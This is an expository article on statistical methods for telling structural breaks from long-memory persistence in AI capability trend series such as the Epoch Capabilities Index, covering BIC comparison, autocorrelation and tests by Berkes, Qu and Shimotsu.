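# Structural breaks and long memory in AI capability trends

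## Steps, slopes and persistent deviations: what has to be told apart

Researchers measure AI progress by scoring models on tests and plotting the scores against release dates. Over a year or two, the record scores tend to fall near a straight line, which forecasters extend to estimate when models will reach some level of capability. When a series like this leaves its line, statisticians can explain it in two ways. There may have been a structural break, meaning that the process behind the series changed at some date and the old line no longer describes it. Or the cause may be persistence, meaning that the process is unchanged but its deviations from the line last, so high values come in runs. If the deviations fade slowly enough, statisticians say the series has long memory.

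When a new model scores above the trend line, deciding whether progress has changed pace means telling apart a step, a change in slope and a persistent deviation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, fitted a line to record-setting models using data from 1 September 2026. For a new record on 12 November 2026, the line predicts a score of 168.0 on the institute's index, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A model released that day with a score of 172 would be four points above the line, or about three and a half months ahead at the line's slope of 14 points a year, but still inside the interval.

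### The two measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard test sets for AI models, into a single score for each model. Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts take their logarithms before looking for a straight line.

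An ECI score or slope is meaningful only in comparison with others. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and old scores shift a little whenever it refits the index. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The data behind an earlier Epoch AI trend analysis fit this rate reasonably well. OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) has a horizon of 22 minutes and its o3 (April 2025) has one of 91 minutes, a difference of about two doublings, and the two models are 11.5 ECI points apart.

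Both measures are test scores, and a break in a test score may not reflect a change in usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which top the ECI.

### The rival equations

Let y(t) be the record at date t, either in ECI points or as the logarithm of the time horizon. The starting level is a, the growth per year is b, and the date of a break is τ. The switch S(t) is 0 up to τ and 1 afterwards. The term e(t) stands for independent errors, and u(t) for errors correlated with their own past. *Changepoint Detection* (Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2022) gives most of these forms for a temperature record, and they apply unchanged to AI scores.

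| Explanation | Equation | Expected gap to the old line after a score 4 points above it |
|---|---|---|
| One line, independent errors | y(t) = a + b·t + e(t) | Zero at the very next record |
| Level shift | y(t) = a + b·t + c·S(t) + e(t) | Stays at the size of the jump, c |
| Slope change | y(t) = a + b·t + g·max(0, t − τ) + e(t) | Widens by g points a year |
| One line, persistent errors | y(t) = a + b·t + u(t) | Closes gradually |
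| Smooth acceleration | y(t) = a + b·t + q·t² + e(t) | Widens faster and faster |

The slope change here is the joined kind, in which the two segments meet at τ, so it produces no jump. In its earlier trend analysis, Epoch AI estimated that ECI growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. A change of that size takes nearly seven months to open a four-point gap from the old trend. A model that is suddenly four points above the line, when its predecessors were all on it, is therefore poor evidence for a joined slope change. It looks more like a level shift or an error of either kind.

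An analyst can also let the level and the slope change at the same date, which amounts to fitting two separate lines. Epoch AI did this in its September 2026 analysis, fitting one line to reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6. The lines are already about 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released.

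The quadratic in the last row is the simplest of several curves that accelerate without a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves. Three consist of straight pieces: a single line, a split into two lines, and a line with at most one breakpoint. The other five can bend upwards without a break date. They range from a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The time-horizon data are already logarithms, so an exponential curve fitted to them means that the horizon itself grows double-exponentially. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, that real accelerations may be continuous, although their detection method looks for a single breakpoint.

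Epoch fitted all eight curves by unweighted least squares. None of them allows for correlated errors, so the comparison doesn't include a model that matches the persistent-errors row of the table.

### Short memory and long memory

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series' deviations from trend at one time and its deviations some number of steps later. That number of steps is the lag. The standard simple model is the first-order autoregression, AR(1):

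u(t) = φ·u(t−1) + z(t)

Each deviation is φ times the previous one plus a new shock z(t), with φ between −1 and 1. After two steps, φ² of the original deviation remains, and the correlation at lag h is φ^h. Statisticians call this kind of geometric decline short memory.

Long memory is easier to see when today's deviation is written as a weighted sum of all the shocks so far. Under AR(1) with φ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, going back in time from the current shock. The usual long-memory model is fractionally integrated noise, which Hualde and Nielsen (2022) describe in detail in *Fractional integration and cointegration*. With its memory parameter d set to 0.3, the weights begin 1, 0.3, 0.195 and 0.150. Shocks one and two steps back count for less than under the AR(1), but those three or more steps back count for more, and their weights shrink only as a power of the lag.

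When d = 0, the deviation from trend depends only on the current shock, and when d = 1 it is a random walk, in which every past shock keeps its full effect. When d is between 0 and 0.5, the deviations are stationary, with constant variance, and they keep returning to the trend, though they may take a very long time. Their autocovariance at a large lag k is proportional to k^(2d−1), which falls so slowly that the sum over all lags is infinite.

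| Lag | AR(1), φ = 0.5 | AR(1), φ = 0.9 | Long memory, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 50 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.005 | 0.09 |

These autocorrelations can also be used as forecasts. Someone who knows only that the latest record is four points above a trend with d = 0.3 should expect 1.7 of those points to remain at the next record and 0.7 at the tenth. With φ = 0.5, they should expect 2 points to remain at the next record and almost none at the tenth.

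In the middle column, an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 is more strongly correlated than the long-memory series at every lag up to 19. Epoch's earlier trend analysis used a 17-point frontier series, a running maximum with one point for each model that set a record on release. The longest lag in a series of that length is 16, so strong short memory and mild long memory are almost indistinguishable in such data.

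The best-known possible source of long memory is aggregation. Clive Granger showed in 1980 that the sum of a great many AR(1) series with different values of φ, enough of them close to 1, behaves like a long-memory series even though no component does. Hualde and Nielsen also list learning models and shocks of random duration. An index that pools dozens of benchmarks, as ECI does, resembles Granger's sum, but his result does not carry over directly, because it holds in the limit of very many components and ECI is not a simple sum.

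Capability scores trend upwards, and the raw values of any rising series are strongly autocorrelated because the early ones are all below average and the late ones all above it. So "long memory" in an AI trend has to refer either to the deviations from the trend or to successive growth rates, not to the raw level. If the deviations have a d between 0 and 0.5, the series eventually returns to its trend line. If the growth rates have a d in that range, fast stretches tend to follow fast stretches. In that case the level, which is the running total of the growth rates, has a d between 1 and 1.5 and wanders away from any line with no tendency to return.

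### What persistence costs

Correlated observations partly repeat one another. Take the mean of n deviations, each with variance σ², and write ρ(h) for the autocorrelation at lag h. The variance of the mean is

(σ²/n) · [1 + 2·Σ (1 − h/n)·ρ(h)], summed over h from 1 to n − 1.

With independent errors, the bracket equals 1. With AR(1) errors and a large n, it approaches 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The n observations then give only as much information about the mean as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones would, or n/3 when φ = 0.5.

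For 17 points, the shortcut gives 5.7 effective observations and the full sum gives 6.1, so the shortcut is accurate enough. At φ = 0.9 it is not. It gives 0.9 effective observations, less than one, while the full sum gives 1.7, and either number is a weak basis for estimating a trend.

Under long memory the autocorrelations have no finite sum, so no fixed factor can discount the sample size. The variance of the mean shrinks only as n^(2d−1), which follows from the growth rate that Hualde and Nielsen give for the running total of such a series. Halving a standard error takes four times as many observations if the data are independent and 32 times as many if d = 0.3. Seventeen points with d = 0.3 estimate the mean about as precisely as 3.4 independent points. The AR(1) with φ = 0.5 gives a more precise estimate from 17 points, even though its neighbouring points are more correlated (0.50 against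 0.43), because its correlations at distant lags are smaller.

Autocorrelation affects fitted slopes in the same way as means. In a long, evenly spaced series with AR(1) errors, the same factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) inflates the variance of the slope, so an analyst who assumes independence at φ = 0.5 draws error bars that are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Chance runs of high scores then look like breaks. Shi and colleagues warn that changepoint methods in general may flag changes that never happened if they ignore autocorrelation. Conversely, ignoring a real break produces runs of deviations that look like persistence.

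### Scoring the rivals

A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so fit alone cannot decide between one line and two. The usual remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2·log L + p·log n

L is the likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed data under the fitted model. The number of parameters is p, and the number of observations is n. The first term measures misfit. With normally distributed errors it equals, apart from a constant, n times the logarithm of the residual variance. The second term penalizes complexity, and the model with the lowest total is preferred.

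If two models were equally credible beforehand, a BIC difference of Δ gives approximate odds of exp(Δ/2) in favor of the model with the lower score. A difference of 2 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, a difference of 6 gives 20 to 1, and a difference of 10 gives about 150 to 1. With more than two candidates, Shi and colleagues weight each model by exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is its distance from the best score, and divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get probabilities.

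In its analysis of ECI growth, Epoch AI fitted a single line and two joined segments to the 17 frontier points. The single line had a BIC of 50.4 and the two segments had 47.0. These rounded scores give odds of exp(1.7), or 5.5 to 1, in favor of the break, and Epoch AI reports 5.7. That is a probability of about 85%, assuming the two models were equally likely beforehand and were the only candidates.

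The segmented model scores 3.4 better than the single line, even though its two extra parameters, a second slope and a break date, add a penalty of 2·log 17, or 5.67. The misfit term must therefore have fallen by about 9.1, which means that the break removed roughly two fifths of the residual variance. But the misfit term treats the 17 points as independent. If the deviations had an autocorrelation of φ = 0.5, the improvement of 9.1 would shrink to about a third of its size, some 3.0 points. That is less than the penalty of 5.67, so the single line would score better by 2.6. This correction is rough and no substitute for a refit, in which the analyst would estimate φ alongside the other parameters of each candidate and score the line with persistent errors separately.

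## Why breaks and long memory look the same

Whether Epoch AI's 17 frontier points are evidence of a break depends on φ, the autocorrelation of their deviations from trend. An analyst has to estimate φ from the same 17 points, and a real break would raise the estimate, so a break can be mistaken for persistence as well as the reverse.

### A bent trend can pass for a random walk

A break produces autocorrelation even in data without noise. For example, suppose 17 evenly spaced points lie exactly on two joined lines, with the slope changing at the middle point. If the slope rises, a single straight line fitted to all the points passes below those at both ends and above those in the middle. Most deviations from this line are therefore similar to their neighbors, and their lag-one autocorrelation is 0.78 whatever the size of the change in slope. With 101 points it is 0.97.

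A random walk also has a lag-one autocorrelation close to 1, because each value is the previous one plus a new shock. Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, credit Pierre Perron with showing in 1989 that economists can easily mistake a series that keeps returning to a broken trend for a random walk with drift. The mistake affects how to interpret a surprising data point, because every shock to a random walk is permanent, while ordinary shocks to a series with a broken trend fade and only the break lasts.

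In Perron's case, a break can be mistaken for d = 1. In *Long memory and regime switching* (journal version 2001), Diebold and Inoue asked whether breaks can also be mistaken for the weaker persistence of a fractional d.

### How rare shifts imitate long memory

Diebold and Inoue measure memory by how the variance of the sum of T successive deviations grows with T. If the deviations are independent, the variance grows in proportion to T. Under long memory, it grows as T^(2d+1), because deviations of the same sign tend to follow one another.

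Suppose a series has no long memory built into it. At each step, its level shifts with a small probability p and otherwise stays the same. The size of each shift is random, with mean zero and variance σ². Independent noise is added to the level.

A move at step s stays in the level for all the remaining steps, so it enters the running total T − s + 1 times. It therefore adds p·σ²·(T − s + 1)² to the variance of the total. Summing over all the steps gives approximately

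p·σ²·T³/3.

If p is a fixed number, the variance grows as T³. That is the rate for d = 1, as it should be, since a level that keeps moving at random is a random walk with long pauses. But suppose that p is smaller in longer series, and set p = c·T^(2d−2) for some constant c. The variance becomes

(c·σ²/3)·T^(2d+1),

which is exactly the growth rate for memory d. The noise adds only a term proportional to T, and for any d above zero that term becomes negligible in a long series.

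Diebold and Inoue let the probability of a break depend on the length of the sample. This assumption is unrealistic, and they call it a thought experiment. It suggests that breaks are likely to be confused with long memory when a series contains some breaks, but only a few for its length.

The match is also looser than the formula implies, because the formula describes an average over many possible histories and a typical single history may look quite different. The expected number of breaks is p·T, or c·T^(2d−1). At d = 0.5 it is the same for every series length. Below 0.5 it shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer, so most long series would contain no break and the variance would come from the few that do. In some of Diebold and Inoue's simulations with small p, the estimates of d form two clusters, one from series without a break and the other from series with at least one.

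Those simulations use a standard estimator by Geweke and Porter-Hudak, which splits a series into slow and fast cycles and measures the power in each. Long memory concentrates power in the slow cycles. A regression of log power on log frequency, using only the slowest cycles, has a slope of about −2d.

With 5,000 observations and a break probability of p = 0.0005 per observation, a series has two or three breaks on average. A nominal 5% test rejected d = 0 in 87% of these simulated series and d = 1 in 59%. It therefore rejected both values in at least 46% of the series, and a researcher would have concluded that d was fractional. With 100 observations and one break on average, the test rejected d = 0 in 36% of cases. It also rejected d = 0 in 17% of cases when there were almost no breaks, so the test itself accounts for some of the rejections in short series.

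Granger and Hyung (1999), in *Occasional Structural Breaks and Long Memory*, studied the same kind of series through its autocorrelations. Write R for the expected number of breaks, σ² for the variance of their sizes and v for the variance of the noise. In a long series, the sample autocorrelation at any fixed lag is close to

1 / (1 + 6v/(R·σ²)).

The lag does not appear in the formula. Two observations usually share the same level, whether they are two steps apart or ten. The autocorrelation therefore drops between lag 0 and lag 1, then declines very slowly. In one example with 2,000 observations, 20 expected breaks, σ² = 0.25 and v = 1, the formula gives an autocorrelation of 0.45. Granger and Hyung's simulated series had 0.44 at lag 1, and its estimated d was 0.75.

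The formula depends only on the product R·σ², so many small shifts should look as much like long memory as a few large ones. This held in simulated series of 200 observations, where a test for long memory was positive 53% of the time with 20 breaks on average and 54% of the time with 10 breaks whose sizes had twice the variance.

The work began with the absolute daily returns of the S&P 500 index, which appear to have long memory, but with estimated parameters that differ considerably between periods. Occasional breaks would explain those differences. One simulated series with breaks had an estimated memory parameter d of 0.78 overall, but 0.34, 0.20 and 0.72 in three of its subperiods. In the published article, *Occasional structural breaks and long memory* (2004), the break model fitted decades of daily returns only marginally better than the long-memory model.

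### How long memory imitates breaks

Now suppose the level is constant and the deviations around it have long memory, with d between 0 and 0.5. An analyst compares a constant level with a level shift, using a BIC that treats the deviations as independent. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026), a paper on forecasting electricity demand, proves that the probability of the analyst reporting at least one break tends to one as the series gets longer.

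The proof weighs what a false break gains against what it costs. Put the false break at a date that leaves a fraction λ of the n observations before it, and give each segment its own mean. The sum of squared deviations falls by

n·λ(1 − λ)·(difference between the two segment means)².

Fitting a false break to a series of length n reduces the sum of squared errors by an amount proportional to n times the squared difference between the two segment means. If the deviations are independent, the squared difference is of order 1/n, so the reduction doesn't grow with the length of the series. Under long memory, the variance of a segment mean shrinks only as n^(2d−1), and so does the squared difference. The reduction is then of order n^(2d), so the false break seems to improve the fit more as the series gets longer.

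The average squared deviation settles near a constant, so the misfit term of the BIC also falls by an amount of order n^(2d). The penalty for the extra parameters grows only as log n, so the fall in misfit eventually exceeds it for any positive d.

A false break can improve the fit even if the two segment means are almost equal at some dates, because the analyst searches over many dates and keeps the best one. Nikseresht shows that the gain from the best cut, divided by n^(2d), converges to a random quantity that is positive with probability one. The result also holds after removing a trend line, because subtracting a fixed number of smooth curves does not change how fast the gain grows with n. It therefore applies to rising series such as capability scores.

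To indicate how soon "eventually" comes, the table gives the expected reduction in the sum of squares from a false break fixed at the midpoint, in multiples of the variance of the deviations. The last column gives the BIC penalty for the two extra parameters, the size of the jump and its date.

| Observations | Independent | AR(1), φ = 0.5 | Long memory, d = 0.3 | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
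| 16 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 18 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 73 | 18.4 |

An analyst who picks the best break date gets a larger cut than those in the table, so false breaks turn up in shorter series than the table alone suggests. Still, the proposition matters mainly for long records. At 16 points, about the length of Epoch AI's frontier series, an AR(1) with φ = 0.5 makes a false break look better than long memory with d = 0.3 does. Autocorrelation of any kind is therefore a concern when testing a series this short.

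Granger and Hyung had made the stronger claim in 1999 that, for any d between 0 and 1, the number of breaks that minimizes the BIC grows without limit as the series gets longer. They also simulated long-memory series without breaks and searched them with a different method, which splits the series repeatedly until a test finds no further change. With a ceiling of 50 breaks, they found 12 in a series with an estimated d of 0.09, 26 in one with 0.50 and 42 in one with 0.81. When they subtracted the fitted levels, the estimated d of the remainder sometimes fell below zero. Subtracting the levels had removed more persistence than breaks alone should account for, and Granger and Hyung took this as a hint that the breaks were spurious.

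Nikseresht's simulations show that long memory can be mistaken for breaks, and breaks for long memory. In long-memory series with d = 0.3 and no breaks, a search that ignored memory found 3.3 breaks on average, while a procedure that estimates breaks and memory together found 0.1. In short-memory series with two level shifts, the estimate of d rose to 0.38, but the joint procedure kept it below 0.07.

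An analyst could describe fourteen years of daily electricity demand in New England as long memory without breaks, as six breaks with almost no memory, or as some of each. With no breaks in the model, the estimated d of the residuals is 0.25. The search that ignored memory found six breaks, the maximum allowed, and including them reduced d to 0.02. The joint procedure found four breaks and a d of 0.12.

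### Two labels for one phenomenon?

Diebold and Inoue concluded from this that, in the circumstances they studied, structural change and long memory are "effectively different labels for the same phenomenon", and that calling one true and the other spurious is of dubious value. Even if the data really contain a series of breaks, they argued, long memory may be a convenient shorthand that forecasts well. They cited simulations by Clements and Krolzig, who generated data that jump at random between a few regimes. Plain autoregressions with fixed coefficients often forecast those data better than the regime-switching model that had produced them.

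Davidson and Sibbertsen (2002), in *Generating Schemes for Long Memory Processes*, object that autocorrelations only partly describe a process. They study a series that fluctuates around a level and switches to a new one at random. The time between switches follows a power law, so very long spells are rare but not negligible. This series has the autocorrelations of long memory, but its running total approaches a process that moves by jumps and has infinite variance, while the running total of fractionally integrated noise approaches a continuous Gaussian process.

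The difference disappears in the sum of a very large number of independent series of this kind, so the two labels are interchangeable there. The benchmark series behind the ECI are unlikely to be independent, because a new training method can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

Forecasts are a more practical test. Suppose a series has followed its trend for a very long time, and then ten records in a row land exactly four points above it. Someone who believes the level has shifted expects both the next record and the tenth from now to be four points above the old trend. Someone who believes the series has long memory with d = 0.3 expects the next record to be 2.5 points above the trend and the tenth to be 1.1 points above it.

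At short range, the disagreement shrinks over time. If the shift is real, the long-memory forecast misses the first shifted record by the full four points, the second by 2.8, the third by 2.4 and the eleventh by 1.5. Nikseresht calls this self-healing. Because the forecast gives weight to the distant past, each record at the new level pulls it up a little further. An AR(1) forecast with φ = 0.5 and a fixed trend line keeps missing by two points indefinitely.

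Diebold and Inoue's argument therefore holds reasonably well for forecasts of the next observation, provided that the shift happened some time ago. It fails for forecasts far ahead, because the break model predicts that the whole gap will persist, while the long-memory model predicts that most of it will close. Forecasting when a trend will cross a capability threshold usually requires looking that far ahead.

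A wrong choice can also make short-range forecasts less accurate. In Nikseresht's tests on two American power systems, replacing the jointly estimated breaks with those from the search that ignored memory raised the error of day-ahead forecasts by 7.8% and 9.1%. Leaving out breaks raised it by only 3.1% and 1.7%. False breaks increased the error more than missed ones because the method discards much of the data from before the current regime, so a false break makes it discard useful observations. Someone forecasting AI capabilities who fits a trend only to the models released after a supposed break takes the same risk, and has far fewer observations to start with.

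Breaks and long memory also suggest different kinds of causes. A break has a date that researchers can compare with outside events, while long memory requires a mechanism that operates all the time. One of the four New England breaks falls on 14 September 2008, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 25 September that includes the date of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy. The match is evidence, though not proof, that the financial crisis changed electricity demand, and a memory parameter can't provide this kind of evidence.

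Financial researchers have debated whether breaks or true long memory better explain order flow, the sequence of buy and sell orders that reaches a market. Buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and the correlation fades very slowly. Some researchers attribute this to herding among traders, others to traders who split large orders and submit the pieces over days or months. Axioglou and Skouras proposed instead that the long memory was mostly an artifact of joining data from many trading days. If the properties of order flow change from day to day, each join creates a break. In about two thirds of the London Stock Exchange series they tested, they could not reject a break in favor of true long memory.

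Gould, Porter and Howison (2015), in *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market*, had about two million or more new currency orders on every trading day, enough to estimate memory within a single day without joining days together. They found a d of about 0.2 on each of the 30 days, and when they did join two days, the result hardly changed. This is good evidence that the currency market has long memory even without breaks between days, but it doesn't settle the question for London shares.

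Another study, by Gerig, used London data that identified the broker behind each order. The correlation between different brokers' orders faded quickly, while each broker's own orders had long memory. This suggests order splitting rather than herding. Both studies made progress by using more detailed data than the combined series contains.

A series can also contain both breaks and long memory. In *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration*, Blevins (2026) applied six estimators of d to French inflation from 1955 to 2025 and obtained values from 0.12 to 0.80. Blevins concludes that the series has both genuine long memory and level shifts, and that the shifts inflate several of the estimates. The range includes 0.5, the upper limit for stationary deviations, so the choice of estimator alone can change whether deviations appear stationary.

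## Choosing a test

Breaks and long memory produce similar patterns in data, so an analyst can't tell which of the two a series contains from a high estimate of d or a detected break. Statisticians have built tests to distinguish them. Most start from a null hypothesis, which the analyst keeps unless the data clearly contradict it. A test's size is how often it rejects a true null, and it should equal the chosen significance level, usually 5%. Its power is how often it rejects a false null.

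When a test has low power, its result depends largely on which explanation is the null. *On Discriminating Between Long-Range Dependence and Changes in Mean* (Berkes, Horváth and colleagues, 2006) proposed a test whose null is a break. In 1,000 simulated long-memory series with no break, each 2,021 observations long, the test rejected a break only 20% of the time at the 5% level. The test proposed in *True or Spurious Long Memory?* (Ohanissian, Russell and Tsay, 2008) has long memory as its null. *A Test Against Spurious Long Memory* (Qu, 2010) applied it to series of 9,000 observations that switch at random between two levels and have no long memory, and the test rejected long memory in only 11% of them. An analyst using either test would have kept the wrong explanation for most of the series. Even the shorter series are more than a hundred times as long as Epoch AI's 17-point frontier series.

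Anyone who wants to claim that AI progress changed pace should therefore use long memory as the null hypothesis, because failing to reject a null of breaks is very weak evidence that one occurred. It also helps to run a second test with breaks as the null. If neither null can be rejected, the series is probably too short to distinguish between them. If both can be rejected, the series may contain both breaks and long memory, or something that neither model describes, such as a smooth curve.

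### Starting from a break

Berkes and colleagues test the null hypothesis that a series has short memory and a mean that jumps once, at an unknown date. The analyst finds the most likely date, splits the series there and checks each part for remaining persistence. If the jump caused all the apparent persistence, both parts should look like ordinary short-memory series. A series with long memory still has it in both parts after the split.

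To find the date, the analyst computes a cumulative sum at each observation k:

C(k) = (sum of the first k values) − (k/n)·(sum of all n values)

When a series jumps upward, C(k) tends to fall until the jump and then climb back to zero, so its largest absolute value marks the break. For each of the two parts, the analyst then computes

T = max |C(k)| / (s·√n),

where n is now the length of the part. The term s² estimates the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus twice the weighted autocovariances at the first q lags. The test statistic is the larger of the two T values. If it exceeds 1.36 (10% level), 1.48 (5%) or 1.72 (1%), the analyst rejects the break in favor of long memory.

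If the series may have two breaks, the analyst cuts the part with the larger T again and compares the largest T of the three parts with a slightly higher critical value. The analyst must fix the maximum number of breaks in advance, and Berkes and colleagues suggest choosing it from a plot. If the series has more breaks than that, an extra break stays inside one of the parts, raises its T and looks like long memory. A change in slope can also raise T and look like long memory, because the null allows only jumps.

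Berkes and colleagues applied the test to the squared daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1992 to 1999, whose volatility seems to change about halfway through. The statistic was 1.341, just under the 10% critical value, so they could not reject the null hypothesis of a break. To check the error rates, they simulated series with a break like the one in the data. At the 10% level, the test wrongly rejected a break in 13.4% of these series and correctly rejected it in 32.5% of the long-memory series. It therefore failed to reject a break in 86.6% of the series that had one and in 67.5% of the long-memory series. Since this result is only about 1.3 times as likely with a break as with long memory, it is hardly any evidence for a break.

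The power is low because a long-memory series often has a calm stretch and a turbulent one, and cutting between them removes the contrast and much of the visible persistence. Lengthening the series helps only slowly, because under long memory T grows as (n/q)^d. With d = 0.35, doubling the length raises T by about a quarter. The number of lags is also a problem for short series. Berkes and colleagues used 15·log₁₀(n), or 49 lags for the Dow Jones series. The same rule gives 18 lags for a series of 17 points, which has only 16.

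In 2012, Yau and Davis proposed a likelihood ratio test that also has a break as its null and long memory as the alternative (Beaulieu, Killick and colleagues, 2019, *Considering long-memory when testing for changepoints in surface temperature*). In a test of this type, the analyst fits both models and rejects the break model if the long-memory model makes the data sufficiently more probable. Neither model is a special case of the other, so the usual chi-squared table for likelihood ratios does not apply. The analyst can instead get a critical value by simulating many series from the fitted break model and computing the ratio for each. Unlike the cumulative-sum test, this comparison uses the whole series at once, but it can mislead when both models are wrong. For example, both might fit a smoothly accelerating series badly and still produce a large ratio.

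### Starting from long memory

The null hypothesis of Qu's test is that the series is stationary with a single d between −0.5 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so failing to reject the null does not establish long memory. The alternative is that the series has level shifts or a smooth trend, and the analyst need not specify the number of shifts or the shape of the trend.

Among the slow cycles of a long-memory series, log power follows a line with a slope of −2d against log frequency. The test uses this line, as does the Geweke and Porter-Hudak estimator. Rare level shifts bend the line. In a sample of n observations, they add power proportional to n/j² to cycle j, the one that repeats j times within the sample. This added power outweighs the noise only up to a j of about √n. The slope is about −2 below that point, as in a random walk, and the line is flat above it. With 1,000 observations,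 the bend comes near the 32nd cycle.

The analyst first estimates d from the m slowest cycles with the local Whittle estimator, which fits a straight line of this kind by approximate maximum likelihood. Qu recommends m = n^0.7, or 125 cycles for 1,000 observations, so that the fit covers both sides of any bend. Let I_j be the measured power of cycle j, f_j its fitted power, and v_j the logarithm of its frequency minus the average over all m cycles. For each k up to m, the analyst computes

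|Σ v_j·(I_j/f_j − 1)| / √(Σ v_j²),

where the upper sum covers the k slowest cycles and the lower sum all m. The test statistic is the largest of these values, leaving out the smallest 2% or 5% of the range of k. If the line is straight, the misfits mostly cancel. If it bends, they accumulate on one side of the bend.

An analyst can do an informal version of the test by plotting estimates of d against the number of cycles used. For 2,960 days of yen–dollar volatility, Qu's estimate was 0.47 and stayed stable as the number of cycles grew, and the test did not reject long memory. For 612 months of US inflation, the estimates changed with the number of cycles the way breaks would make them change, and the test rejected long memory at the 5% level.

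A rejection means the series contains level shifts or a smooth trend, but the series may also have long memory. Qu suggests checking for long memory by locating the shifts, estimating d within each segment and testing whether d is zero in all of them. A rejection also doesn't distinguish a sudden break from a gradual acceleration, since either can cause it.

Strong short memory can make the test wrongly reject long memory. Qu simulated series of 500 observations with d = 0.4 and an added autoregressive coefficient of 0.8. The test wrongly rejected long memory in 35% of them at the 5% level, and longer series did not reduce the error rate. The remedy is to fit a model with both kinds of memory and filter out the short-memory part before testing, which kept false rejections mostly below 5% at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations.

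Qu also compared the test with five others on six kinds of series with breaks or trends. With 3,000 or more observations, it had the highest power for five of the six. *A multivariate test against spurious long memory* cites a second simulation study, by Leccadito and colleagues, in which Qu's test also ranked first. An R package on CRAN runs the test. Tests with the same null hypothesis can give different results on real data, however. On 1,632 months of northern hemisphere temperatures, Qu's test and two of the others rejected long memory at the 1% level, while the other three did not reject it even at 5%.

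Seventeen points are far too few for this test. They give m = 7 cycles, four below the expected bend and three above it. In theory, an estimate of d from m cycles has a standard error of 1/(2√m), or 0.19 for seven cycles. The real error is probably larger, since Blevins found a standard deviation of 0.078 in simulated series of 500 observations, where the formula gives 0.067.

**Aggregation.** Adding up a long-memory series in blocks, such as days into weeks, doesn't change d. In the test by Ohanissian and colleagues, the analyst estimates d using blocks of 2, 4, 8 or more observations and tests whether the estimates agree. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the long memory is probably spurious.

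In Qu's simulations, this check had the most accurate size of all six tests but very little power. At 9,000 observations, it detected between 11% and 46% of the series with breaks or trends, depending on their type. Ohanissian and colleagues reached a power of 100% with 610,304 observations, a sample size rarely available outside minute-by-minute financial data. Grouping 17 capability scores into blocks of eight would leave only two data points.

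**Splitting.** Every stretch of a long-memory series has the same d as the whole. Shimotsu (2006), in *Simple (but effective) tests of long memory versus structural breaks*, cuts the series into b equal blocks, estimates d in each and compares the results with the full-sample estimate. Each block's estimate uses m/b cycles, where m is the number used for the full sample, so short memory biases all the estimates about equally. The combined differences follow a chi-squared distribution with b − 1 degrees of freedom.

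Breaks disrupt this agreement because a short block contains fewer of them than the full series. When Shimotsu cut simulated series of 5,000 observations with occasional level shifts into eight blocks, the average estimate of d fell by up to 0.2. Two or four blocks worked better overall because eight produced too many false rejections. At 240 observations, the check had little power against most kinds of break. An analyst who split 17 points in half would have three cycles for estimating d in each half. By the same formula, the two estimates would have to differ by about 0.8 to be significant at the 5% level, but the whole range of stationary long memory is only 0.5 wide.

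**Differencing.** Shimotsu also proposed a check that needs less data. If a series has memory d, the filter (1 − B)^d, where B shifts the series back one step, should leave only short memory. The analyst estimates d, applies the filter and runs two standard tests. A KPSS test on the filtered series checks for leftover persistence, and a Phillips–Perron test on its running total checks whether the filter removed too much.

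Covering the common kinds of break requires both the KPSS test and the Phillips–Perron test. A series whose level shifts at random is close to a random walk with noise, so a filter with d = 0.4 removes too little memory. The KPSS test caught such series reliably, while the Phillips–Perron test had no power. For a series that moves back and forth between two fixed levels, the filter removes too much memory, and the Phillips–Perron test was reliable while the KPSS test had no power. The two tests could still detect breaks at 240 observations, particularly when the estimate of d used 40 or more cycles. They also reject when short memory has biased the estimate of d, so a rejection may mean only that the estimate is wrong.

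**Forecast errors.** An analyst who mainly wants to know whether a forecast has stopped working can test its errors directly. Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, fit a model to the first part of a series, leave it unchanged and look for a jump in the average squared error of its later forecasts. They repeat this for a range of starting periods and take the largest statistic. The null hypothesis is that accuracy stays constant, and the test allows the errors to have long memory.

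In simulated series of 500 observations, a standard version that ignores long memory rejected a true null too often at every setting tested, and more often as d rose. The robust version was slightly too cautious on average and had more power. A rejection may not mean that growth changed, because noisier data also raise squared errors. The test is designed for a single break. Kreye and Sibbertsen explain that in 2024 no method for estimating several break dates was robust to long memory.

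### Comparing the models without a null

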